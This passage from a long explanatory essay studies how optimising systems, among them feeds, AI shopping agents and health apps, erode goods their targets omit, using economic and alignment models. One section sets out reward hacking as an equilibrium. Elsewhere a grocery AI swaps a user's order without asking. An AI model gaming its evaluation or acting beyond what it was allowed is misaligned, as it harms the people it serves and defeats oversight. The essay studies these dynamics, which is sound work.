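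Their result depends on the *frontier*, the set of states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Assuming the attributes have upper and lower limits, they prove that some tradeoff proxy brings overall value down to a given level or below, however the system searches, if and only if the frontier contains a state whose value is at or below that level.

The first half of the proof shows that if every state on the frontier is good, no tradeoff proxy can do much damage. A target that rises with every attribute must reach its maximum on the frontier, because from any other state the system could raise one attribute without lowering the rest. The second half shows that a bad state on the frontier is the maximum of some target. No possible state beats the bad state on one attribute while matching it on the rest, so the possible states are separated from all the states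 that would beat it. Cross and colleagues construct a surface between these two sets that touches the possible states only at the bad one. They then define a target that is constant on the surface and increases beyond it, so the bad state is the target's maximum.

In one of their examples, an AI agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its target rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every mix that uses the full budget is on the frontier, including the one where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. That mix maximises some target that rises with both attributes, so the owners could get that outcome even if the system measures satisfaction perfectly and includes it in its target.

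Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such targets exist, not that they are likely. To estimate the likelihood, they would need to know which targets training tends to produce. A tradeoff proxy can even lead to the worst possible state, but only if the set of possible states has a shape they consider unnatural.

The feed example suggests that moderate errors in the weights do much less damage than leaving attributes out. Suppose the target includes all four attributes but gives revenue and quality three times the weight of the other two. The system ends at about (6.7, 6.7, 2.2, 2.2), worth 17.9, compared with 14.1 when the target omits diversity and well-being. At ten times the weight, the value is 15.5. No fixed positive weights bring any attribute to 0 in this example. Bringing one to 0 would take a target whose exchange rates change with the quantities, which Cross and colleagues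 also allow.

Counting an omitted good at a third of its proper weight relative to the other goods thus recovers almost two thirds of the value lost by leaving it out. This is a reason to include even a rough measure of a good in a target, unless scoring might spoil the good, as it might with unstructured rest.

### Paying people for what can be counted

Economists studied the same difficulty in human workers long before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer and a worker who has several tasks. The employer doesn't observe effort, only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each signal. The worker then chooses efforts to suit herself, weighing the bonuses against the cost of the work to her. Given that response, the best contract for the two of them together maximises

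*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

where *t* is the list of efforts, *B* is their benefit to the employer and *C* is their cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making her income uncertain. It grows with her aversion to risk, *r*, with the size of the bonuses, *α*, and with the noise in the signals, Σ.

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the worker's cost depends only on her total effort. A bigger bonus for one task then draws effort away from the others. Their main illustration is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, which the tests did not cover.

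An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a day's teaching is worth √*a* + √*b*, where *a* and *b* are the hours spent on tested and untested skills. On a fixed wage, a conscientious teacher works eight hours and divides them evenly, which is worth 4. With a bonus for test scores, she works ten hours but spends them all on tested skills, which is worth only about 3.2.

A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even if test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. This assumes teachers will do a reasonable day's work without a bonus. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this may explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also cite research finding that electronics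 companies tend to employ their own sales staff when some of a salesperson's performance is hard to measure. These patterns fit the theory, although economists have other explanations for how companies divide up work.

It isn't obvious what a weak incentive would be for software, which does not get paid. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer one answer. They give each quality of an AI system's output, such as accuracy or brevity, a weight *w* for how much the principal cares about it. The system behaves as if the weight were

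*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

if evaluators score that quality, and (1 − *λ*)*w* if they don't. Here *r* is the weight that the evaluation gives the quality, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real aims. Wang and Huang prove that a system with limited effort to spend puts too little of it into the qualities that nobody scores.

If two qualities are equally valuable but only one is scored, with *w* and *r* both equal to 1 and *λ* equal to a half, the system treats the unscored quality as half as important as the scored one. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system divides its effort 80 to 20 when 50 to 50 would be best, and the output is about 5% worse. As *λ* approaches 1, the unscored quality's share of effort approaches zero, as in Theorem 1. A weak incentive corresponds to a low *λ*.

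Wang and Huang's proof assumes that effort spent on one quality never improves another, which is often false. This assumption is in addition to their axioms, which they present as ones that nobody working on AI alignment could deny. And a low *λ* protects only what the principal cares about. If the retailer gives no weight to Margaret's pride in choosing her food, neither will a shopping service that perfectly follows the retailer's real aims.

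### Speed, uncertainty and people who respond

Theorem 1 describes the state optimisation ends in but, as Neth stresses, not how long it takes to get there. A feed could lose its diversity in a week or in fifty years. Companies also change their targets, so many real systems may never get near the final state. The remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose rely partly on people changing targets before the damage is done.

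The model also leaves out chance. Neth suggests treating each attribute as an average over possible outcomes, in which case the theorems still hold. But people also care about how misfortunes combine. A bad night's sleep and a quarrel with a friend may be much harder to bear on the same day than a month apart, and separate averages for sleep and friendship don't capture this. Uncertainty also makes harm harder to detect. If Margaret is unhappier this year than last, the cause may be the feed or the loss of a friend.

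Attributes that rise together are a more serious omission. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the usual economic distinction, in which two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that raising any attribute always uses up some of the budget, which excludes cases where an omitted good helps the target. If rest lowers blood pressure, a health app scored only on blood pressure has a reason to protect its user's rest, at least until more rest stops helping. Step 3 of the proof then fails, because taking away rest frees nothing that the app can use.

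The same good can both help and hinder a target. A feed may lose minutes of use tonight when a user goes to bed, but gain some next month because she hasn't grown sick of it and deleted the app. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether the company measures the feed's performance over an evening or a year.

People can also respond by leaving, which is not possible in the model as it stands. Suppose the user of the four-attribute feed deletes the app if its overall value to her falls below 16. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), the best the system can now do for its target is (7, 7, 1, 1), which is worth exactly 16. The possibility of her leaving keeps diversity and well-being above their floors, and she loses 2 units of value instead of 3.9. It does not protect her from losses that leave the value at or above 16. That threshold may also fall, because someone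 who has adapted to a poorer feed will put up with less.

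## What changes when many systems act on one person

The calculations so far gave one system control of a whole budget. Margaret has five systems, built for five principals, and their number can matter in three ways:

- *Coverage*: more systems may mean that more of what she cares about is somebody's target.
- *Rivalry*: systems that draw on one shared resource take it from each other, and also from whatever nobody promotes.
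- *Interaction*: one system's output becomes another's input, so the two together may have an effect that neither has alone.

Coverage helps her. Rivalry and interaction can help or harm, though goods that nobody promotes tend to lose from rivalry.

### Coverage

If a person's only software is a feed, no system targets her blood pressure. A health app fills that gap, and a budgeting app may do the same for her savings. In the four-attribute feed from the previous section, two separate systems that each target one attribute with half the budget would reach an overall value of 14.1, compared with 10 for a single system that targets one attribute. The attributes that neither system targets would still end at 0.

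*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which several badly aligned systems can serve a person well. In the paper, a user called Alice chooses an action after taking advice from several AI models. Each model's provider has a utility function, which scores every combination of action and circumstances, and none of these functions needs to resemble Alice's. The condition is that some weighted sum of the providers' functions, with no negative weights and a constant added if necessary, stays within a small error of hers in every case.

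Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models. Each model favours good treatments but also the drugs of the company that sponsors it. To use invented numbers, suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 5, and each model adds 4 for its sponsor's drug. The model sponsored by A's maker scores the drugs 10 and 5, and the one sponsored by B's maker scores them 6 and 9. The averages are 8 and 7, each 2 more than the drug's worth to the patient, so the biases cancel out when the drugs are compared.

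Competition then helps Alice. Suppose any one provider could lead her to her best action by making its model fully informative. In equilibrium no provider can gain by changing its model, so each already does at least as well as it would if Alice took her best action. Her utility is a weighted sum of theirs, apart from the small error, so she must also do about as well as she would by taking that action. Collina and colleagues prove related results for a user who sometimes makes mistakes, and for one who tries all the models and keeps the best.

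An unmeasured good breaks the condition. Suppose two actions differ only in that one leaves Alice calmer, which is worth 3 to her, and no provider cares about calm. Every provider scores the two actions equally, so every weighted sum of their scores does too, and it must be wrong by at least 1.5 about the value to Alice of one of the actions. Adding providers doesn't help unless one of them cares about calm or about something that tends to accompany it.

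Collina and colleagues also tested how easily the condition holds. They wrote a prompt to stand for a person's moral views, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and used every version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. A blend of the versions matched the original much better than any single version did. They found similar results with film ratings and real people's answers to opinion polls.

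This is evidence that a blend of models can be better aligned than any of its parts. But a hundred rephrasings of one prompt all share the same aim, so their errors have a good chance of cancelling. A retailer's system that optimises margin is not aiming at Margaret's happiness, so there is less reason to expect its effects on her to cancel with those of other systems. Alice also makes the final decision herself, whereas Margaret's grocery service swapped her crackers without asking.

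### Comparing what platforms offer

More platforms also means a better chance that one of them has what a person wants, provided she can tell which. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, imagine that each user has a software agent of her own, which collects recommendations from competing platforms and picks one. An item has a true value *r* to her, between 0 and 1. The platform can exaggerate, so that the value it reports is

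*r* + *λ*(1 − *r*)

where *λ* is 0 for an honest description and 1 for a claim of perfection.

If the agent takes these reports at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim perfection, because none would win more users by claiming less. The agent then can't tell the platforms apart and picks at random. Suppose a user leaves a platform whose items are worth 0.7 for a market of four platforms, with items worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. She now gets 0.5 on average, which is less than before, even though one of the four platforms is better than the one she left.

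Zheng and colleagues' remedy is a record of how far each platform's past items fell short of their descriptions, which the agent subtracts from the next report. It can only update the record of the platform whose item she consumed. They prove that her average gain over staying with her original platform is at least

*G* − *n*Ψ/*T* − *δ*/2*ν*

Here *G* is what she would gain from accurate comparisons, *n* is the number of platforms, *T* is the number of choices she has made and Ψ is the cost of learning about one platform. The last term allows for platforms that keep changing how much they exaggerate (*δ*), and *ν* is how random the agent's choices are. The number of choices she needs therefore grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In the paper's worst case, a user leaves a platform worth 0.5 to try the 29 others in a market of 30. One of them is perfect, the other 28 are worthless,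 and all of them claim to be perfect. Her first 15 choices are worth at most 0.1 on average.

In simulated markets where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users gained an average of 0.048 in value on a scale from 0 to 1, but about a third lost value. In markets built from Amazon product data, the average change was slightly negative, but too close to zero to tell whether users gained or lost overall. Zheng and colleagues measured value by how closely a product's description matched the user's profile and request, and they don't claim to have measured anyone's satisfaction.

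Their agent also corrects only for faults that show up in the value it observes. If a video is exactly as relevant as the platform promised but keeps the user up until two in the morning, the agent records no fault against that platform.

### Sixteen waking hours

Better comparisons don't give a person more time. The following example is invented only to show what happens when several systems compete for a fixed amount of it.

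A person has 16 waking hours. Each of *n* systems spends effort *x* to win some of them, and gets the share

*x* / (10 + total effort)

Rest gets the share 10/(10 + total effort). The 10 is there because rest attracts her a little even though nobody promotes it. All 16 hours would be worth 100 to a system's owner, and each unit of effort costs 1.

Each owner adds effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. Write *S* for 10 plus the total effort. The extra share from one more unit is (*S* − *x*)/*S*², so the owner stops when

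100(*S* − *x*)/*S*² = 1

Every owner faces the same condition, so they all choose the same effort, which must be (*S* − 10)/*n*. Substituting this for *x* gives

*nS*² − 100(*n* − 1)*S* − 1,000 = 0

and solving for *S* gives these results:

| Systems | Effort of each | Share left for rest | Hours of rest | Owners' combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 31.6% | 5.1 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 17.1% | 2.7 | 34.4 |
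| 4 | 17.0 | 12.8% | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 11.0% | 1.8 | 7.9 |

Her rest falls by well over two hours when the second system is added, and by about one more hour in total when the next eight are added. Rest never falls below 10%, however many systems there are, because that would require *S* to exceed 100, and the owners would then be spending more than the time is worth.

A single owner of all the systems would leave her more rest than rival owners would. Moving her time from one of its systems to another earns it nothing, so it considers only the total and chooses a total effort of 21.6 whether it owns one system or ten. This leaves 31.6% of her time for rest. When two rivals own one system each, about 71% of each extra minute one of them gains comes from the other and only 29% from rest. This competition, known as business stealing, reduces her rest and also lowers the owners' combined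 profit from 46.8 to 34.4.

The 10% floor comes entirely from the numbers chosen. If all her time were worth 1,000 to an owner instead of 100, one system alone would leave her 10% of the day for rest, and the floor would be 1%. The direction of the effect depends less on those numbers, because in this model each new system reduces rest as long as the whole day is worth more than 10 to an owner.

The example also assumes that the effort does Margaret no good and that every system competes for the same hours. The second assumption doesn't hold for her insurer, which uses her data and money but hardly any of her time, or for a pill reminder that takes ten seconds a day. Where systems do compete for time, researchers can check how much of it comes from rest by removing one app from people's phones and seeing how they spend the time they get back.

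### If she pushes back

So far the person in the example has done nothing to protect her rest. Suppose she can, perhaps by silencing notifications or arranging to meet a friend. Suppose also that each unit of effort costs her as much as it costs an owner, and that a whole day of rest would be worth 100 to her. Rest is now one more contestant, and its first 10 units of effort are free.

She keeps half the day against one system, a third against two and a fifth against four. She makes no effort to resist ten, because another unit of effort would gain her rest worth only about 0.98, less than the effort itself, so she is back at 11.0%. People who seem not to care about their free time may be in the same position, where resisting one app makes almost no difference.

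If a day of rest were worth 400 to her, she would keep 76% of it even against ten systems. But doing so would take about 64 units of effort, which is at odds with resting.

The arithmetic is the same if an app maker defends her rest because it earns money when she rests. This case combines coverage and rivalry. Such an app would help her a lot if it had only one or two rivals, but it would not be worth running in a crowded market.

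### Addictive platforms

Deleting an app is a different kind of resistance, because the app's owner then gets nothing. Deletion is central to the model in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), which also lets each platform choose how to compete.

One user faces several platforms. Each platform chooses an *addictiveness*, *d*. The user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join, and then divides her time among them. If she gives time *a*₁ to one platform, *a*₂ to another and so on, her payoff is

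*u*(*a*₁, *d*₁) + *u*(*a*₂, *d*₂) + … − *C*(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …)

where *u* is what she gets from a platform and *C* is the cost of her time, such as lost wages or leisure. Her total time also has an upper limit. The service is free, and a platform earns revenue in proportion to the time she spends on it.

Addictiveness lowers what a user gets from a platform for any given amount of time, but raises the value of spending one more minute there. Ichihashi and Kim mention infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications as possible examples of addictive features. Habit formation can produce both effects, because a user of a more addictive service needs more time on it to feel as satisfied as before. She would therefore rather join less addictive platforms, but once she has joined, she spends more time on the more addictive ones.

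Competition gives a platform reasons to be both less and more addictive. A user with alternatives loses little by dropping one service, so each platform has to be good enough to keep, and being less addictive helps with that. But a more addictive platform can also take users' time from its rivals. Ichihashi and Kim prove that competing platforms always choose some addictiveness, at the level where the user is indifferent between keeping all of them and dropping one.

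Which effect is stronger depends on how scarce her attention is. Ichihashi and Kim illustrate this with *u* = 1 − *e*^(−(*a* − *d*)) and subtract 0.5 for each unit of time she spends. The figures below are separate calculations using those formulas, with time in arbitrary units.

| | One service | Two rival services | Two services, one owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time limit 0.6** | | | |
| Addictiveness | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
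| User's payoff | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| **Time limit 1.2** | | | |
| Addictiveness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0 |
| User's payoff | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

When a user's time is limited to 0.6 and only one service is available, she spends all of that time on it even if it isn't addictive, so the monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive. Two rivals do gain from addictiveness, because each can take time from the other. They leave her worse off than the monopolist did, despite offering her twice as many services.

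With a limit of 1.2, the user has spare time that a lone service can try to capture. The service's owner raises addictiveness until she is barely willing to join, and her payoff falls to zero. In this case, a rival helps her because she can threaten to leave.

The last column shows that, at either limit, the user is better off when the two services share an owner than when they compete. At a limit of 1.2, she already wants to spend all her time on the two services, so a common owner has no reason to make them addictive. Ichihashi and Kim prove that common ownership is better for the user whenever attention is scarce enough. They also prove that, for any fixed amount of attention, it is better for her once there are enough platforms, provided that the first moments on a non-addictive service are extremely valuable to her. When attention is plentiful, competition is at least as good for her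 as common ownership.

These results assume that an owner with nothing to gain from addictiveness will choose the level the user likes best. Ichihashi and Kim remove that assumption by making addictive features costly to build. If the cost is high enough, rival platforms choose more of these features than a common owner would, however much time the user has. The platforms would then earn more if they all agreed to a limit, since each pays for features that mostly cancel out the others'.

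Ichihashi and Kim compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it. Unlike a pasture, though, a user can decline to join. This is why a monopolist can be worse for her than several rivals, even though a sole owner would look after a pasture.

Their model and the 16-hour example describe different losses, and a real person could suffer both. When the time limit is 0.6, the user spends 0.6 on platforms in all three cases, so competition makes her time there worse without taking more of it. In the 16-hour example, competition takes hours away from rest.

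The argument in *Addictive Platforms* depends on features that make a service worse but harder to put down. If a feature makes a service both better and more absorbing, as a good plot does for a television series, Ichihashi and Kim find that competition improves quality regardless of the amount of attention. They leave it to later research to sort real features into these two kinds. In the model, platforms that earn only from subscriptions choose zero addictiveness, although users can still end up worse off after paying the subscription price.

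The user also has to recognise addictive features before she joins. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits someone who does, and who may stay away because of them. A user who notices them only later can't put the same pressure on platforms in advance, so competition would probably protect her less.

### When a rival becomes more addictive

A platform's best policy can change because of what its rivals do, even if its own users and content stay the same. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified model of Instagram. At each visit, the app chooses how far to favour revenue over the user's interest in coming back by setting a value *i* from −6 to 6. Revenue from the visit is 1 + *i*, and the user's interest changes by −*i*.

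Her interest starts at 0. While it is between 0 and 6, she opens the app on 60% of days, which Calvano and colleagues call healthy usage. Once it reaches 6, she opens the app on 90% of days, and they call her addicted. If it falls below 0, she leaves for good. The company values a day's revenue 5% less for each day it has to wait for it.

The company can leave her interest at 0, which is worth 12.4 in total. Or it can give up 6 units of revenue at the start, perhaps by showing fewer adverts, to raise her interest to 6. That is worth 12.1, so the company leaves her interest at 0.

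Now the rivals start to serve more addictive content. If she skips Instagram for a day, she may get hooked on something else, so her chance of opening Instagram the next day halves. The company now loses more when she skips a day, so it has more reason to work at keeping her. Leaving her interest at 0 is now worth about 9.4, and raising it is worth about 10.7. The company's best policy is to get her addicted, and she opens the app on more than 80% of days instead of 60%.

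This is one numerical example, and Calvano and colleagues assume that the rivals change their content, whether or not doing so is profitable. The example also relies heavily on the label "addicted". Elsewhere in the paper, the same quantity stands for the user's satisfaction with the app, and here the company raises it by treating her better at its own expense. A user who sees fewer adverts and visits more often may be delighted. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, addictiveness makes her worse off by definition, but here the harm depends on what else she would have done with those days.

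### Several principals, one agent

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher had one employer, but in *Common Agency*, the economists Bernheim and Whinston (1986) study an agent whom several principals try to influence independently and at the same time. For example, a sales representative might carry three manufacturers' products. Each manufacturer pays her commission and wants her to spend the day on its own goods.

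Bernheim and Whinston prove that, whatever she does, the manufacturers together pay no more than it takes to get her to do it, but she may still do the wrong thing. Their competing offers lead to an efficient choice only if, by colluding, they could have got the ideal choice for what it would cost without an incentive problem. If her effort is hard to observe and she dislikes an uncertain income, that condition will usually fail, and competition between the manufacturers then causes a further loss.

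Margaret resembles a common agent, but her five principals act on her without employing her, so she lacks a common agent's main protection.

A sales representative can turn down an offer that doesn't make up for the trouble it causes her. If a third product line would take up her evenings, she will want more money for it, so the manufacturers have to consider her evenings even though none of them cares about them. In a companion article, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) describe *delegated* common agency, in which several parties voluntarily hand certain decisions to the same agent. Margaret gets a free feed or a convenient delivery but, unlike the representative, no payment that rises as she loses more of her evening. Her insurer raises the premium without needing her to do anything.

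In the theory, an agent also chooses her action after seeing the offers. But Margaret doesn't know what her systems aim for, and the grocery service had already changed her order. Strictly, each system is the agent of its own principal, and Margaret is the person they act on. The theory would fit better if she used one AI assistant that retailers, insurers and advertisers paid to steer her. That assistant would be a common agent, although unlike Margaret it would have no free time to lose.

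### Outputs that become inputs

Rivals can harm a person without exchanging any information. Their systems interact only if something connects them. That connection may be the person herself, as when Margaret's feed raised the pulse that a device was recording. Companies, including shops and insurers, may also pass data to each other.

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that the side effects of optimisation are often linked in this way. In their water cooler example, employees who no longer meet may lose trust and morale, and lower morale then harms the company in ways that queue length does not measure. They call for mapping such feedback loops before deciding where to intervene, but their argument is conceptual and not supported by data.

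A small invented loop shows how two harmless systems can add up to a harmful one. Suppose each alert from Margaret's health app makes her search for heart symptoms, and the feed responds with *f* extra alarming stories on average. Each story raises her pulse enough to set off *g* extra alerts on average. One alert in the morning then leads to a total of

1 + *fg* + (*fg*)² + (*fg*)³ + … = 1/(1 − *fg*)

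alerts over the day. If *f* and *g* are both 0.5, the total is 1.3, which she would hardly notice. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3. If their product reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and something outside the loop has to end it, such as Margaret switching off her phone. A tester who tried the health app on someone without the feed would see one alert and conclude that all was well.

The connection could also protect her. A health app could use the same data to break the loop by muting the feed whenever her pulse rose. Whether it does depends on what the app optimises and whether the feed's owner allows it.

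Testing products one at a time can't detect how their effects combine. An experiment on two systems needs four groups of people: one with neither system, one with each system alone and one with both. Suppose a feed alone reduces evening rest by 20 minutes and a health app alone reduces it by 10. If people with both lose 30 minutes, the effects add up. If they lose 50, the interaction accounts for the other 20. If they lose only 22, the two systems are probably interrupting some of the same minutes.

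Such experiments need many participants. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so the random variation in all four groups adds up. Detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size for one of the systems. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of systems. Margaret's five systems form 10 pairs, while 20 apps form 190 pairs and can be switched on and off in over a million combinations.

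Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind across health, shopping and news. Collina and colleagues tested coverage against real people's opinions, but the models of rivalry above are theoretical, and the case for interaction rests on an analogy with medicine. A cheaper first experiment could test one pair of products with an obvious link, such as a wearable heart monitor and a news feed, to see whether people who use both check their pulse more often than would be expected from the separate effects of each.

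## How far engagement departs from what users say they value

Researchers know more about feeds than about Margaret's other systems, because they can compare the posts a feed selects with what people say about those posts. Feeds optimise for *engagement*, recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*. A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, on reflection. If the two always agreed, a feed that maximised engagement would give its users roughly what they would have asked for.

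### How a feed picks the next post

A feed is a *recommender system*, software that chooses and orders what a user sees from a large stock of items. When she opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, usually from accounts she follows plus some from strangers. A trained model then estimates how likely she is to take each of several actions on each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

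In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of user action, including replying, retweeting (passing a post on to one's own followers) and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A few days earlier, Twitter had published the weight it gave each action. In *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, New York University's CSMaP research centre interpreted them to mean that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets.

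Here is how those weights would rank two posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Weight | Friend's holiday photo | Insult aimed at a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 27 | 1% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.39** | **1.13** |

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the insult scores almost three times as much. If the weight on replies were below 2.5, the photo would rank higher. The formula also weights a furious reply the same as a friendly one.

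Companies choose between versions of a ranking system by giving some users the new version and others the old one, then comparing the two groups on measures such as time spent or return visits. A change that makes people use the app more will usually pass, whatever they think of it afterwards.

Twitter became X in July 2023, and its ranking has changed a great deal since. In January 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the code of a rebuilt system, *X algorithm*, in which a model based on its chatbot Grok replaces all the hand-made features of the old one. The system also subtracts points for predicted actions such as blocking an author. But after an update in May 2026, xAI still described the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, so the example above still represents the method fairly, though not the current weights.

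### One user with two selves

A platform can produce a bad feed without being greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy but can only see what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away.

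Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which they call the content's "moreishness". When it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. When it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while she is interested, and after each item her interest continues with probability *q*, which they call the content's "span". The time an item takes would be worth *W* to her elsewhere.

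A visit therefore has two phases. During the first she is glad to be there, and it lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second she has had enough but keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Over the whole visit:

value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

She stays away if she expects the value to be negative. The figures below are separate calculations from these formulas, with *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

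| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to stop viewing, a user views more of it and gets less out of it, until she quits. Her engagement is highest just before then, when her visits are worth nothing to her, so the platform sees what looks like steady success followed by a collapse it can't explain.

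Suppose the platform had improved its content instead, so that each item is worth 1.6 and she wants six of them. A visit would then be worth 3.6. The platform would record six items, as it did when moreishness rose to 0.5 and the value of a visit fell to 1.5, so it couldn't distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

Moreish content can also be better. If each item's value were 1.5 + *p*, the user would do best with *p* at about 0.55, when she views 6.2 items and the visit is worth about 4. Engagement and value rise together up to that point. As *p* increases further, engagement keeps rising to a peak of 11.9 items, where the visit's value is back to zero.

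Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available, it must either tempt her more strongly to keep going or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. The second can happen without any weakness of will. For example, a viewer who wants to fix a tap may happily watch eight videos when one short video would have been enough.

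The model judges what is good for the user only by the reflective self's view, which is a debatable assumption. A man who says he wants documentaries but always watches quiz shows may be describing the person he would like to be. The model also assumes, as Ichihashi and Kim's does, that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them beforehand.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect engagement systems to favour users' quick reactions over their considered judgements. Quick reactions are more frequent and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers it as a framework, without new data.

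### A click worth 1 and a click worth 99

Engagement can fail to measure value even when users have perfect self-control, because a click counts the same however much the user valued the item. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model this problem in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*.

On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items are worth 1 to everybody, apart from random variation. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small fraction of users and −1 to the rest, with an average of zero. For example, if one user in a hundred is a fan of a niche item, it is worth 99 to that user.

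An ordinary user picks something 84% of the time if both items are popular, and 76% of the time if one of them is niche, so the platform loses some clicks when it shows niche items to find their fans. It gains little from finding them, because a fan already clicks on 84% of her visits without niche items, and that can rise to 100% at most. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy with the most engagement never shows niche items, so the platform never learns who the fans are.

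They compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and drops the niche items if the user's choices suggest she is not a fan. It needs no measure of value, only clicks. Its advantage depends on how much the platform cares about future visits:

| Weight on each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
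| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

So a patient platform could raise the average value to its users by half while losing almost no clicks. All of that gain goes to the fans, whose share of users shrinks towards zero in the case behind these figures. Everyone else sees a few items they don't want and is otherwise unaffected. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which tastes varied more smoothly, and the conflict appeared when high values were rare. They tested none of this on real users and left out boredom and inconsistent preferences.

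Even so, the model shows how a feed could lose a lot of value for a tiny gain in its target, as in Neth's happiness and beauty example.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

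The results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. On a bell curve, an increase of 0.06 SD moves a score from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and an increase of 0.47 SD moves it to about the 68th.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
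| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts that the engagement ranking chose, which doesn't support the claim that engagement is simply the opposite of what users want. But newest-first is a weak baseline because it makes no attempt to find good posts, and a system trained on enormous amounts of behaviour barely beat it at showing people what they wanted to see. The engagement ranking did worse on politics, and anger was the emotion it amplified most. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so behaviour and stated preference differed here.

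Milli and colleagues also ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and happier than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and fewer posts from the other side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. So what people say they want can also leave out things that matter, such as hearing from opponents.

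The study covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the newest-first feed, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them. That probably made the two sets of tweets more alike, in which case the study understates the difference. The answers may also be unreliable, because people marking "yes", "no" or "indifferent" for the nineteenth tweet in a row are unlikely to reflect much.

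### The time people would rather not have spent

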